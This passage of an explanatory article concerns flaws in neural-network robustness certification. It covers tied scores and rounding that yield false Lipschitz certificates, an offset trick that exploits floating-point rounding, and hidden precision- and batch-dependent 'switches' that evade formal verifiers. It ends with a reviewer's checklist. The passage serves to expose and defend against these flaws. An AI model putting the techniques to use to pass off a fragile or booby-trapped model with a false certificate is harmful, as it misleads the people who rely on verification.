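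- The program certified any input whose class scores were all equal, at every radius. Such an input lies exactly on the decision boundary, so its true distance is zero.
- With extremely small weights, rounding turned the Lipschitz constant into zero, which also certifies every radius.

To demonstrate the first flaw, they repeatedly halved the weights of one layer of an ordinary MNIST network and doubled those of the next, which leaves the network's behaviour essentially unchanged. The program reported that 98.42% of test images were correctly classified and robust at an ℓ2 radius of 1.58. Attacks within that radius changed the labels of 8,682 of the 10,000 test images, all of which the program had certified as robust.

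Tobler and colleagues wrote a replacement that uses Gram iteration and exact fractions, and checked the code itself with a proof tool. On three networks trained normally with GloRo, the replacement certified only 0.02 to 0.30 percentage points fewer images than the flawed program. The flaws therefore had little effect on results reported in good faith, but someone could exploit them to publish a fragile model with a false certificate.

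### Rounding inside the network

Even the replacement program's proof applies to an ideal network that calculates with exact real numbers, while actual networks round after every operation. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, searched for certificates that are false because of this rounding. For the three normally trained networks, the search found them only at radii between about 4×10⁻⁸ and 2×10⁻⁶. It found none at the usual radii.

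Murray then added a constant of a million or more to every unit in the last hidden layer and subtracted its effect in the next layer. With exact numbers, the two changes would cancel almost completely. But 32-bit floating-point numbers near a million are 0.0625 apart, so adding 0.03 to a million and then subtracting a million gives 0. The altered MNIST network still had 98.33% accuracy, and its certificates barely changed. But an attack found images with a different label within the certified radius of 24 test images on MNIST, 204 on Fashion-MNIST and 370 on CIFAR-10, and it may have missed others.

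The solution is to require a larger margin. Murray certifies an input at radius ε only if, for every rival class $j$,

$$m_j(x) > L_j\,\varepsilon + E_j,$$

where $m_j$ is the lead over that class, $L_j$ is the most the lead can change per unit of distance, and $E_j$ is a proven limit on the rounding errors at the input and everywhere within the radius. This check rejected every false certificate that the searches had found. On MNIST it reduced the share of certified images only from 95.74% to 95.50%. On CIFAR-10 it reduced the share from 46.12% to 18.90%, although measurements from a 64-bit run of the same network raised it again to 32.95%.

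### Networks that change with the machine

Verifiers have a related problem with rounding. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ equals 0 because the 1 is lost in rounding, while in 64-bit it equals 1. The order of operations also matters, since 2²⁴ − 2²⁴ + 1 equals 1 in both.

Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, used sums of this kind as hidden switches in MNIST networks. One network had 98.11% accuracy in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% in 32-bit arithmetic. Another had 0.11% accuracy when it processed one image at a time and 98.11% when it processed ten on the same graphics processor with the same software, because the batch size changed the order of the additions.

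They then tested ten verifier set-ups, including versions of β-CROWN, a forerunner of the 2026 competition winner. All ten detected the easiest order-based switch, and four detected a harder one. None detected the hardest order-based switch or the switch based on precision. The hardest order-based switch did not activate on any machine they tried, so the failure to detect it is still theoretical, but the precision switch worked as designed.

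More exact arithmetic in the verifier would not help, because the proof would still be about a different calculation from the one the deployed network performs. Szász and colleagues suggest that a proof is sound only if the deployed network runs its operations in a fixed order and the verifier uses the same order, precision and rounding rules.

### Which failures need a deliberately built network

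Gradient masking and wrong CLEVER scores occur in networks that nobody designed to deceive. Power iteration can also underestimate the norms of an ordinary network, though the effect on the GloRo networks was small. The error with equal scores needs a specially chosen input but no change to the network. The many false certificates at radius 1.58, the rounding failures at normal radii and the hidden switches all came from deliberately altered networks.

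Developers who test their own models should therefore worry most about weak attacks. Anyone who downloads a model with a certificate should also worry about the proof and recompute the certificate with a program they trust.

### A reviewer's checklist

For distances measured by attacks:

1. Extend the curve to a radius where accuracy must fall to chance, and check that it does.
2. Compare one-step, iterative and gradient-free attacks. The iterative gradient attack should be at least as strong as the others.
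3. Look for rounding, randomness, sorting or other steps that could mask the gradient, and check that the attack approximates or averages over them.
4. Run the attack on a version of the model with planted label-changing perturbations, and count how many it finds.
5. Attack the model with and without any added component, using the best attack for each.
6. Save the altered images, and use a separate program to check their labels, pixel range and distance from the originals.

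For distances certified by proofs:

1. Find out whether the number is a proven bound, a bound that holds with a stated probability, or only an estimate.
2. Check that every norm in the calculation comes from a method that bounds it from above.
3. Attack the model inside the certified radius. A single success refutes a deterministic certificate.
4. Try inputs with tied scores, and rescale neighbouring layers in ways that should not change the result.
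5. Compare the precision, software, hardware and batch size in the proof with those in deployment, and measure accuracy under each combination.
6. If the model comes from an untrusted source, require a certificate that accounts for rounding in the network itself.
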